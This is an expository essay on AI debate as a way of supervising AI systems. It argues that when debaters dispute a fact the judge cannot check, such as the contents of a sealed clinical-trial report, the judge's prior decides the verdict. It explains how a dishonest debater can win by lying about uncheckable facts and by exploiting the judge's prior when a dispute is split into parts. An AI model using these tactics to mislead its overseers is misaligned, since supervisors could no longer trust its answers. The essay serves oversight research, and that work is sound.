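# How a judge's prior beliefs decide AI debates about facts the judge cannot check

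## The debate game and the claim a judge cannot check

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted to address a weakness in training AI on human judgments, where a system learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. This training works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones, but on a hard enough task an answer may have a flaw that no human rater can see. In a debate, a second system as capable as the first tries to find that flaw. The method runs into trouble when the debaters disagree about a fact that the judge cannot check.

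### How the game works

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning. The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick whoever said "the most useful true thing".

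The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which puts Bob ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further argument that would change the judge's mind, Alice resigns. The debaters follow one line of argument, without discussing beaches or the weather in February, on the assumption that a capable opponent would have chosen a better line if one existed.

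The verdict matters mainly as a training signal. Over many debates the debaters learn which answers win, and after that a user can take the answer without reading the argument. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, warned in an interview with Filan (2021) against concluding much from one transcript. A win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side played well and raised the criticisms that mattered.

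Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, lying loses more often than it wins, so training should remove it. They hope the game then settles into a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by switching alone) where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They prove a theorem about which problems debate can decide with an idealised judge, but they treat the central claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings.

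Bob ends the holiday debate by claiming that an expedited passport takes two weeks. A judge with a phone could check this in a minute, so Bob would risk being caught if he made it up. But if the judge has no phone and Alice replies that the service takes two months, the judge cannot tell who is lying, even though the argument has narrowed to one plain fact, as the design intends.

### Who picks the answers

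In the proposal, the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may argue for the same thing, so neither is assigned to fool the judge. Irving and colleagues considered this an advantage, partly because it avoids explicitly training a system to deceive. A follow-up paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), adds that strong players should often tie if telling the truth is the winning strategy, because a debater who contradicts a true statement would lose.

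In most experiments, the experimenter instead takes a question with a known answer, assigns the true answer to one debater and a false one to the other, and counts how often the judge picks correctly. Irving and colleagues planned their first experiments this way. People may be inclined to tell the truth in ways that AI systems are not, so with human debaters the experimenter has to assign someone to lie. And if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play optimally would end up honest.

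In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) followed this pattern with human debaters, many of them from a university debate team, who each defended one of two answers to a reading-comprehension question. Two studies from October 2026 do the same with AI debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They also had to tell each debater to argue one consistent position, since models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift into agreement. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had the debaters accuse different suspects in detective stories, one guilty and one innocent.

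There are exceptions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested open debate, in which one debater argues for whichever answer the same model would give if asked directly, and the opponent argues for the other. It compared this with a single AI that chooses an answer and argues for it unopposed. Judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice when there was an opponent, and slightly worse at accepting a right one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) dropped assigned sides and used debate for training. A model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a second copy of it writes a critique, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. But the answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so the two copies hardly ever dispute a fact hidden from the judge.

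The difference matters for such disputes because a debater who chooses freely can fit the falsehood to the judge, while an assigned falsehood comes from the experimenter. Studies with assigned sides therefore give little evidence of how well a tailored falsehood would work. Liu and colleagues also told both debaters not to invent facts or bring in outside evidence, so their experiment tests slanted presentations of a shared story, not outright lies about something the judge cannot see.

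### The coin that nobody shows

Irving and colleagues dealt with this difficulty in a sentence while discussing questions too large to put in front of a person, such as whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports the theory of cosmic inflation. The debaters can handle the size by revealing small pieces of the picture as they become relevant, but the pieces have to be impossible to fake. They give the example of a coin flip, which two debaters cannot usefully argue over if nobody ever reveals the coin.

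So the game relies on debaters making statements, which may be true or false, and showing evidence, which has to be genuine. The statements direct the judge's attention to the piece of evidence that matters, and the judge decides from that evidence. When the debaters cannot show the coin, they can only make statements. If Alice lies and calls heads, Bob can only respond by saying "tails", which Alice could have said just as easily.

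Experimenters have mostly built the second sort of move into their set-ups. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the proposal, was accompanied by an image game in which debaters could say anything about a hidden picture, but any pixel they revealed was real. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues could not read the story under discussion, but they could see short quotations from it, highlighted in yellow to certify that they were verbatim. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* gives much the same reason why debaters trained to win do not immediately start making things up, which is that they can, and should, back factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run.

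The assumption also appears in theoretical work. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a game in which both debaters know the true state of the world and pick their answers simultaneously. In the version they analyse most closely, the debaters make claims about individual features of the world, and the judge can verify one feature per debate. Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of the analysis because, they argue, an opponent can point out a lie and the judge can then test and penalise it. That simplification is fair for features the judge can test, but it does not apply to the hidden coin, which the judge cannot test.

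### Too long to follow, or simply missing

A judge can fail to settle a claim for two reasons, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists separately as "lack of domain knowledge" and "limited cognitive capacity". They are easy to confuse because in both cases a weaker judge faces stronger debaters. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may depend on facts of medicine and law that the judge never learned. The best move in a game of Go is hard to find because it takes more calculation than a person can do, even though everything relevant is on the board.

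Debate suits problems like judging a move in Go. A novice cannot say whether a move is good, but can watch two strong programs play on from it and count the score at the end. Similarly, in a long calculation, the opponent picks out the step that fails and the judge checks only that step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that, in an idealised setting, for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the problem therefore adds a roughly constant amount of checking. In that setting, working out the answer takes a long computation from the input but no outside facts.

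Breaking an argument into smaller parts doesn't help a judge who can't check the facts it depends on. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about the average of a very large dataset, in which the debaters could divide the data into smaller and smaller parts, disputing the average of each, until they reach a single entry. If the judge can open that entry, debate has overcome the problem of the dataset's size. But a judge who can't open any entry is left with a smaller claim that they still can't check.

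In this report, a factual claim is uncheckable if the judge cannot test it during the debate by observation, by calculation or by consulting a trusted source. A claim can be uncheckable even if evidence for it exists. For example, Barnes told Filan that debate is bad, or at least extremely inefficient, at extracting rules of thumb whose main support is that they worked on all the data a model has seen. Nobody can go through all that data whenever such a rule comes up.

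In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI were looking for physics puzzles to use in debates between people, and *Writeup* describes their trouble with one about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation for it. The team did not expect debate to work when a debater can offer only empirical evidence without an explanation, and preferred to avoid such questions. That was reasonable for a group studying reasoning, but it leaves out a large share of what people want to know.

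The published experiments can mislead on this point. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes debates in which the debaters are more capable than the judge from debates in which they have information the judge lacks. Irving and colleagues had deliberately substituted the second kind for the first because AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people. Debate experiments still often study a judge who lacks decisive evidence, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes.

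Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat an unaided judge when the debaters had an article the judge could not see, and had mixed results when everyone had the same material. But in the first case the debaters could quote the article, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was really in it, so the judge had reliable access to part of the missing information. The result therefore does not show that debate helps when the judge cannot check any of it.

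### The judge's prior, and a confidential trial report

A judge who cannot check a claim usually still has some opinion of it. The prior is the probability the judge gives a claim before hearing the debaters. Plausibility is the everyday word for the same thing, and it is handier when comparing claims.

Experimenters can ask judges for their priors. Michael and colleagues had each judge write down a probability before the opening statements. Their questions concerned obscure science-fiction stories, so the judges had almost no basis for an opinion, and in 91% of debates the prior lay between 45% and 55%. Judges are seldom so neutral about real questions. Carro and colleagues wanted judges with opinions, so they designed their study to have about half begin with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

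Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion rather than by whether its logic holds. Having a prior resembles belief bias but is not a fault in a judge. They ask whether any argument could let the honest debater win once the opponent has opened with a falsehood the judge already believes. Better judges or better instructions might reduce belief bias, but they would not give a judge the contents of a document the judge has not read.

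The outcome of a debate can depend heavily on what the judge finds plausible. *the limits of ai safety via debate*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a deliberately silly example in which a time traveller tries to convince someone from 1800 that the traveller played the video game Fortnite that day, while an equally well-informed opponent denies it. The listener would need to understand electricity, computers and the internet. Rohin Shah replied that full understanding is unnecessary, since the listener only has to find the claim about electricity more plausible than the counterclaim. This answers the worry about understanding, but it makes the outcome depend entirely on what a person in 1800 would find plausible, which may well favour the opponent.

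A more sober example, used from here on, is a hospital committee deciding whether to start using a new drug. The committee is the judge, and one AI debater argues for the drug while another argues against it. Both have read the full, confidential report of a clinical trial, which the committee will not see before it has to decide. The debaters agree on the drug's price, its dosage and how well it works, and disagree only about strokes. The debater arguing against the drug says the trial found more strokes among patients who took it than among those who did not, and the other denies this. The committee should reject the drug if the report contains that finding and accept it otherwise.

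Before the debate, the committee thought there was a 10% chance that the report contained such a finding. Asking the debaters for more detail doesn't help, because the committee can't read the report to check what they say. One debater can cite a page and give the number of strokes in each group, and the other can give different numbers for the same page. The committee knows that both have read the report and that one of them is lying about it, but it can't tell which one from these details.

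## How a long debate comes down to one claim

The hospital committee's dispute concerned one finding in one report. Most questions people would want to ask AI systems involve far more facts, so debate narrows the dispute to one claim. One debater supports its answer with a few smaller claims that together imply it. The opponent picks the one it rejects, and they then argue only about that claim. They keep splitting the disputed claim this way until they reach one small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins this final claim wins the debate.

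### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues explain the procedure with the question of how many primes there are up to 2<sup>n</sup>. Testing one number is quick, but there are 2<sup>n</sup> of them, and the best counting method they knew of still takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps. In the debate, Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, and subtracting gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts must be wrong, because two correct counts can't add up to an incorrect total. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after n rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests to see whether it is prime. For a range of about a billion numbers, this takes thirty rounds, and the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test one number.

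Barnes and colleagues wrote out a small version for human players. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To account for the extra prime, this debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and then that two of them are between 5 and 10. Only 7 is prime in that range, unless "between" includes 5, in which case the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. To stop debaters from exploiting this kind of ambiguity, the rules allow cross-examination, in which a debater asks a separate copy of the opponent what an earlier statement meant. Once the dishonest debater has committed to a definition, splitting the range once or twice more would force them to claim that 6, 8, 9 or 10 is prime.

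The same halving works for a long computation. Alice gives the state of the machine at the midpoint and at the end, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until they disagree about only one step.

Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem about PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem (its square or cube, for example), however long the computation takes. For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer if both sides play optimally. As far as anyone knows, a polynomial-time judge working alone can decide far fewer problems.

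The proof uses the textbook fact that every PSPACE problem can be written as a statement of the form "there is a move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a move for Alice such that ...", ending in a condition that is quick to test. The judge tests that condition, and Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the whole statement is true. The condition depends only on the question and the debaters' moves. In the prime debate, the judge can test the last number using only the number itself.

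### The same debate about sealed files

Suppose 1,024 patients took the committee's drug in the trial, and each has a sealed file. Both debaters have read every file, but they disagree about how many record a stroke. The true number is 31. The committee knows that about 3% of patients like these have a stroke over such a period, so it gives each file a 3% chance of recording one and expects about 31 in total.

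Alice, the dishonest debater, says the total is zero, so she must also say that each half of the files contains no strokes. Bob picks a half that does contain some. After ten halvings, the 1,024 files are down to one, which records a stroke. Bob says it does, Alice denies it, and the committee can't open the file to check. The committee thinks any given file is 97% likely to record no stroke, so it decides for Alice. It would have done the same if Bob had led the debate to any of the other 30 files that record a stroke.

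The answer zero wins no matter who goes first. If the honest debater opens with 31, the dishonest one follows the splits down to a file that the honest debater says records a stroke, denies it, and wins because of the judge's same 97% prior. A system trained on these verdicts would therefore learn to answer zero.

But the committee doesn't believe this answer. If strokes in different patients are independent, the chance that none of the 1,024 files records one is 0.97<sup>1024</sup>, or about 3 in 100 trillion. The committee made a sensible guess about one file, and as a result rewarded a total it considers almost impossible.

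Irving and colleagues noticed a similar failure in debates about simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the result is extremely improbable. They suggested that the honest debater could sometimes expose this by pointing to an overall quantity that behaves implausibly, though they doubted that such a quantity always exists. For the patient files, the total is an obvious candidate.

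### What the choice of file tells the judge

The committee mistakenly treated the last file as a random draw, when Bob had picked it knowing what was in all of them. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that one of the debaters is honest. Under that assumption, if Alice is honest, no file records a stroke and Bob is bluffing. If Bob is honest, he has led the debate to a file that does record one, which he could do if any such file existed. So the committee should consider how likely it is that *any* of the 1,024 files records a stroke. Its own beliefs make this practically certain, so it should decide for Bob.

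The rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote tell judges to concentrate on the final round and to read the earlier ones only for context. A judge who followed these rules strictly would still decide for Alice.

A judge who does reason this way is safe from the claim of zero, but only because zero is such an unlikely total. Suppose instead that the drug causes strokes, that the files record 50 of them, and that Alice claims 31. She leaves out 19 strokes, and Bob leads the debate to one of those 19 files. A committee that considers only this file decides for Alice, as before. A committee that allows for Bob's choice has to ask whether 31 or 50 is the likelier total, and if strokes occur at a rate of 3%, then 31 is about 240 times as likely. It decides for Alice too. (If the committee were less sure of the 3% the odds would be smaller, but they would still favour her.)

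Once the committee allows for how Bob chose the file, it is therefore left with the opinion about the total that it held before the debate. In ten rounds of splitting, it has learned only which two totals are in dispute.

### What later theorems assume about the last answer

Theoretical work since 2018 has mostly tried to make the debaters more realistic, and it has left the judge's final answer as an assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that all earlier theory treats human judgment as a black-box oracle, an imaginary device that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. The theorems are about how to use few of the oracle's answers. This section goes through what each theorem amounts to if those answers are only the judge's priors.

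The 2018 theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might be able to win only by doing an impossible amount of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem. In the simplest one, a debater writes out the whole computation, the opponent points to a step, and the judge checks that step, consulting the oracle if necessary. The number of consultations doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The oracle represents human judgment, but it can also represent outside information such as search results or sensor readings. If somebody could open the patient files, the oracle could supply their contents.

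If the oracle answers only from the committee's prior, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the debate reaches the answer the full computation would give with this oracle. That answer may not match the files. Suppose the question is whether more than ten files record a stroke. The oracle answers "no" for each of the 1,024 files, so the full computation outputs "no". By the theorem, the debater who defends "no" wins, even though 31 files record a stroke.

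Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which human answers vary. A debater states what share of people would say yes to a question, and if the opponent objects, the judge polls people and compares the result with that share. Suppose 3% of the people polled about any file guess that it records a stroke. The computation would then count about 31 strokes and answer yes, even if no patient had ever had one.

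This version requires that small changes in people's answers have little effect on the result. The average of many yes-or-no answers meets this condition, but whether the number of yeses is odd does not. The condition doesn't help with the files because it covers only small changes, and an answer of 3% about a file that does record a stroke is wrong by 97 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that real oracles will be flawed. They leave open how to handle wrong answers to some questions, and how to separate doubt that comes from the judge's lack of knowledge from randomness in the matter itself.

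*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. For example, a quick test may show that a huge number is not prime, although no one can find its factors. If the dishonest debater splits the claim that the number is prime into many smaller claims, each that a certain range contains no factors, the opponent knows that one of them is false but can't tell which.

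In this protocol one debater, the prover, still splits the question, but the other, the estimator, only gives a probability for each part. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it gains the size of the error, and if it is wrong, it loses that amount. The protocol measures the error against the estimator's own later probabilities in every round but the last, when it uses human judgment. The proof that an honest prover wins relies on that human judgment, because an estimator could give false probabilities in every round, leaving the human to supply a true answer at the end.

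Suppose the debate reaches a file that records a stroke, the estimator gives a stroke a probability of 3%, and the prover correctly says that 3% is too low. If the judge can open the file, the prover scores 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. If the judge can't open it and answers "no stroke" based on prior beliefs, the prover loses 0.03 despite being right. If judges who can't open the file vary, and 3% of them say "stroke", the prover's average score is zero. The estimator then does best by predicting what the judges think, and the contents of the file have no effect on its score.

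In their paper's example, two debaters argue about a large change to some software and narrow the dispute to which version of a library is running in production, which a person can look up.

Li and colleagues improve on this protocol by having the opponent pick parts at random. Suppose a claim holds if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, a paper picked at random from her list of supporting papers has at least a one-in-four chance of not supporting it. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single error would overturn the claim, and the opponent wins by pointing this out. An exact count of 31 strokes would fail for the same reason.

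Suppose an honest Alice claims only that at least ten files record a stroke, and lists the 31 that do. Her claim is robust, because she would have to be wrong about 22 of the 31 for it to be false. But Li and colleagues have a human judge settle the final claim, which is about a single file that her opponent picks from the list. A judge who thinks any file is 3% likely to record a stroke will say that this one doesn't, so Alice loses whichever file is picked. Picking at random is likely to select a false entry if the list has enough of them, but the judge still has to recognise it as false.

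The 2026 result on Debate Query Complexity, which measures how much a judge has to read, also depends on the judge being able to check the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that about 20 bits are enough for an input of a million bits. Most of those bits tell the judge where to look. Picking out one file from 1,024, for instance, takes ten bits. In their model, the judge can then read the true input at that place.

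Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge who can't read the deciding bit will get some debates wrong. They take two inputs that differ in a single bit and have opposite right answers. They then construct one transcript that fits both, in which each debater argues as it honestly would if the input favouring its side were the real one. A judge who never reads the bit sees the same debate in both cases, has to give the same verdict, and is wrong in one of them. They use this to prove that the number of bits the judge must read can't fall much below the logarithm of the input's size. The argument applies directly to a sealed file, where even reading the entire transcript wouldn't help the judge.

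### The assumption in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes what relying on debate in practice would require. It outlines a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The system is an AI agent that an AI company has trained through debate and uses for research inside the company.

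They explicitly state their assumption about judges, which they call "good human input". It requires human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, to reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that reach a judge. They divide this into two claims. The first is that the judges' systematic error relative to reality is limited, and the second is that the imitation adds only limited systematic error of its own. Random errors worry them less because they expect these to average out over training.

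The committee's errors about the files are systematic, because it answers "no stroke" for all 31 files that record one. A more thorough debate wouldn't help. Buhl and colleagues justify debate as a shortcut for a process that would follow up every possible argument and ask a judge about every end point, which is impractical. For the patient files, this process would ask the committee about all 1,024 and get the answer "no stroke" each time, so debate would also give a count of zero strokes.

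Buhl and colleagues give biases, emotions and failures of reasoning as examples of systematic error. A committee with none of these faults would still be wrong about the files. Buhl and colleagues' claim covers this error, since it compares the judges' answers with reality, but some of the evidence they suggest for it would not. They propose checking human judgments against known answers in fields such as mathematics, where a judge can usually work out whether a small final claim is true. They concede that the results may not carry over to other fields, and expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their case to establish.

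A few wrong verdicts may also do a lot of damage. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how debaters learn from a judge's verdicts over many rounds. It constructs problems on which the best learner that makes no random choices makes a fixed number of mistakes, d, if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k. This result allows the wrong verdicts to come at the worst possible moments, so it doesn't refute the hope that random errors cancel out. But errors that come from a prior aren't random, so that hope doesn't apply to them.

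Lechner and colleagues also question the theorems' assumption that the debaters' advantage over the judge is that they can compute more. They think AI systems are more likely to be ahead mainly because they have learned facts that people haven't. If so, debates will often end on a claim the judge cannot check, such as one about the contents of a sealed file.

### Questions left out of the experiments

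OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human debaters can't show how often this would happen, because Barnes and colleagues left out questions that only observation could settle, like the slinky puzzle. One of their six criteria for a good debate question was that the debaters could answer it by understanding the problem.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) puts this more generally. It distinguishes between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising over data, and says that debate is for verifying reasoning.

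Even the physics puzzles that passed the test led to final claims that were hard to judge. Barnes and Christiano mapped parts of the honest argument for two of them. In one map, the widest disagreement at any end point was between 96% and about 100% probability. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

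Barnes and Christiano also found that simply naming a winner encourages overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore proposed scoring the debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, with a heavy penalty for being confident and wrong. This scoring requires knowing whether the claim is true, so for a claim about a patient's file, somebody would have to check the file.

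## Why an assertion and its denial cancel out

Call the debater who tells the hospital committee that the trial found extra strokes A, and the one who denies it B. The committee's prior of 10% for A's claim makes the odds 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the exchange should change those odds as follows:

odds after the debate = odds before × P(exchange if A is right) ÷ P(exchange if A is wrong)

The committee updates its earlier odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this exact exchange if the report contains the finding, divided by its probability if the report does not. If A wants to win, A will report strokes either way, and B will deny them either way. The two probabilities are then equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. The committee learns nothing from the exchange because it would have heard the same claims whatever the report contained.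 Contradictory testimony can still be informative when what the witnesses say depends on the facts.

Kovařík and Carey use the logarithmic form of the rule, in which each argument adds a number to the judge's belief. The number is positive if the argument is more likely when the answer is yes, negative if it is more likely when the answer is no, and zero if it is equally likely in both cases. Debaters in their model can only reveal true features of the world, so many of their arguments add a nonzero number. Uncheckable claims that a debater would make whether the answer is yes or no add zero, no matter how many there are.

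This assumes the debaters would say the same things whether A is right or wrong, and they might not. Suppose truthful debaters cite a page of the report 90% of the time and liars only 30% of the time, each independently of the other. In today's debate, A cites a page and B doesn't. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 if A is right and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 if A is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 21. The committee's odds that A is right rise from 1:9 to 21:9, or 70%, so it should reject the drug.

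But a liar can cite a page as easily as an honest debater can. Once committees start deciding this way, debaters who are trained to win will all learn to cite pages, and the ratio goes back to 1. The same would happen with any other sign of honesty that a liar can copy just as easily.

### The best accuracy any judging rule can reach

We can derive a limit that covers all possible signs at once. Let f be the judge's rule, where f(a, b) is the probability that the judge decides for A when A sends message a and B sends message b. The rule can be good or bad, and it may take the prior into account, favour detail, or involve tossing a coin.

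Suppose that either debater can send any message, true or false, without penalty, that the judge learns about the disputed fact only from these messages, and that each debater wants only to win. A then tries to maximize f(a, b), and B tries to minimize it. This is a zero-sum game, and every finite zero-sum game has a value, v. A has a strategy, possibly randomized, that wins with probability at least v whatever B does, and B has one that keeps A's probability of winning at or below v whatever A does. If both play optimally, A wins with probability v.

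The game is the same whether or not the report contains the finding. The debaters can send the same messages and want the same thing, and the judge, who cannot see the report, applies the same rule. So v is the same in both cases, and A wins just as often when wrong as when right.

Let p be the probability that A is right. The judge gets the answer right if A is right and wins, or if A is wrong and loses:

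accuracy = pv + (1 − p)(1 − v)

This is an average of p and 1 − p, with weights v and 1 − v, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. A judge who skips the debate and always picks the likelier side already achieves that larger value. Irving and colleagues made the same point, without a proof, about the coin that nobody reveals.

The debaters' messages may still contain information in this game, but the judge cannot use it to make better decisions. Suppose the committee always accepts the drug. A loses whatever A says, so A might as well admit it when the report contains no such finding. An outsider could then learn the truth from the transcripts. But if the committee started to base its decisions on the transcripts, A would have a reason to stop admitting this.

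In the derivation, each debater has a fixed side, as in most experiments. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers. If the judge favours the more plausible answer, both debaters will then choose it, whatever the report contains. If the judge favours neither answer, both could choose the true one, but they would do just as well by both choosing the false one.

### When the truth limits what debaters can say

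*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) is the closest formal treatment. As here, the judge commits to a rule that turns two messages into a probability of winning, and each side's chance of winning is the value of a zero-sum game. But in their model, the true state of the world limits which arguments each debater can make, so the game changes with the truth and the judge can learn from who wins. Without that limit, their model gives the result above.

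Heckett and Conitzer's running example shows how much the limit matters. A politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. The minimum wage rose in 40 of 200 historical periods, and 32 of those rises support one side and 8 the other. An economist for each side must submit four supporting examples, which the politician checks. Both economists can find four, so the examples alone don't settle the question. But under one rule Heckett and Conitzer propose, the politician announces a random ranking of all possible submissions and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 different sets of four, and the one with 8 can make only 70. The better-supported side therefore has the highest-ranked valid set about 99.8% of the time.

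If the politician could not check the examples, either economist could submit any of the roughly 65 million sets of four periods. Both would submit the top-ranked set, and the politician would again have to guess.

### Longer debates and better questions

Adding more rounds does not remove the limit. In a long debate, a debater's strategy is a plan for what to say after every possible exchange, and a liar can follow any plan that a truthful debater can. Heckett and Conitzer fit debates with several rounds into their model by treating the whole plan as a single message. Longer speeches don't remove the limit either, because they make the same extra messages available whether A is right or wrong.

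Letting the judge ask questions doesn't help either. The choice of questions is part of the judging rule, and each answer is another message the judge cannot check.

Some questions do produce evidence. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a single AI about a claim, and it counts a check as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the AI answers. Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule meets all 20 requirements about speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks any of them, checking one at random against fixed records has at least a 1/20 chance of exposing the error. A false claim therefore passes at most 19 times in 20, while a true one always passes if the person makes no mistake. Passing multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by at least 20/19, or about 1.05. The paper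 does not count a question that only asks for clarification as evidence, although such a question may help the person decide what to check next.

The committee has no fixed records to check the debaters' answers against, so all its questions about the report are requests for clarification in this sense.

### The committee's options

For the hospital committee, p is 10%. Choosing a judging rule comes down to choosing v, the probability that A wins:

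| Committee's rule | v | Correct if the report contains the finding | Correct if it does not | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decide for B, as the prior suggests | 0 | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Decide for each side in proportion to its prior | 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Ignore the prior and treat both sides alike | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always decide for A | 1 | 100% | 0% | 10% |

No rule is more accurate than following the prior, which is right 90% of the time. But in about ten of every hundred decisions like this one, the drug's trial did find more strokes, and the committee would wrongly accept all ten. The committee wanted expert debaters mainly to warn it of dangers it did not expect, and it would miss every one of those dangers even though its overall accuracy may look like successful supervision.

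If the committee decides in proportion to its prior, it sides with A in one debate out of ten, at random. This might happen if it handed each case to one member and a tenth of the members were convinced that the drug causes strokes. The committee would be right in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of debates. It would now catch one of the ten dangerous drugs, but it would also reject nine of the ninety others.

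Even-handedness reduces accuracy far more. Suppose the committee sets aside its prior beliefs and judges only the speeches, by the same standards for both sides, so that swapping the speeches would swap the verdict. Neither debater then has an advantage, so each wins half the time and the committee does no better than a coin toss. Telling judges to decide purely on the arguments would lower their accuracy from 90% to 50% here, even though it sounds like good practice.

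Whatever the prior, the two accuracy figures in each row, one for when the report contains the finding and one for when it does not, add up to 100%, because they are v and 1 − v. Any increase in the share of dangerous drugs that the committee catches therefore comes with an equal increase in the share of safe drugs that it rejects. Soundness, meaning that a false answer cannot win against a competent honest opponent, would require both figures to be 100%. A committee that considers a missed danger much worse than a needless rejection may prefer to always decide for A, but it could do that without a debate.

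The overall figures also assume that the committee's 10% prior is accurate. If 60% of trials like this one actually found more strokes, a committee that followed that prior would be right only 40% of the time.

### When experts with an interest can inform a listener

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that nobody can check and that the speaker loses nothing by making. They have studied it since the early 1980s, and in many of their models it informs the listener. In the debate game, what the debaters want, what they can say and what they lose by saying it are the same whatever the truth is. In the models where experts are informative, at least one of these depends on the truth.

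*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a single expert whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) works through an example that can be thought of as choosing a dose on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the expert knows the best dose, and any dose is equally likely to be best. The expert always wants a dose 0.025 higher than the best one. The listener cannot believe exact figures, because the expert would exaggerate a little if the listener did.

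However, the expert can truthfully report which of four ranges contains the best dose, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the listener then picks the middle of that range. Suppose the best dose is exactly 0.1. The expert would like 0.125, which is equally far from 0.05 and 0.2, the middles of the two lowest ranges. If the best dose is slightly lower, the expert prefers 0.05, and if it is slightly higher, the expert prefers 0.2, so lying about the range would only hurt the expert.

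This works because the expert wants a higher dose when a higher dose is better. With a larger bias, the expert can credibly report fewer ranges. An expert who wants about 0.11 too much can report only two, and once the bias reaches 0.25 the listener learns nothing. A debater is a more extreme case, wanting the same verdict whatever the truth is.

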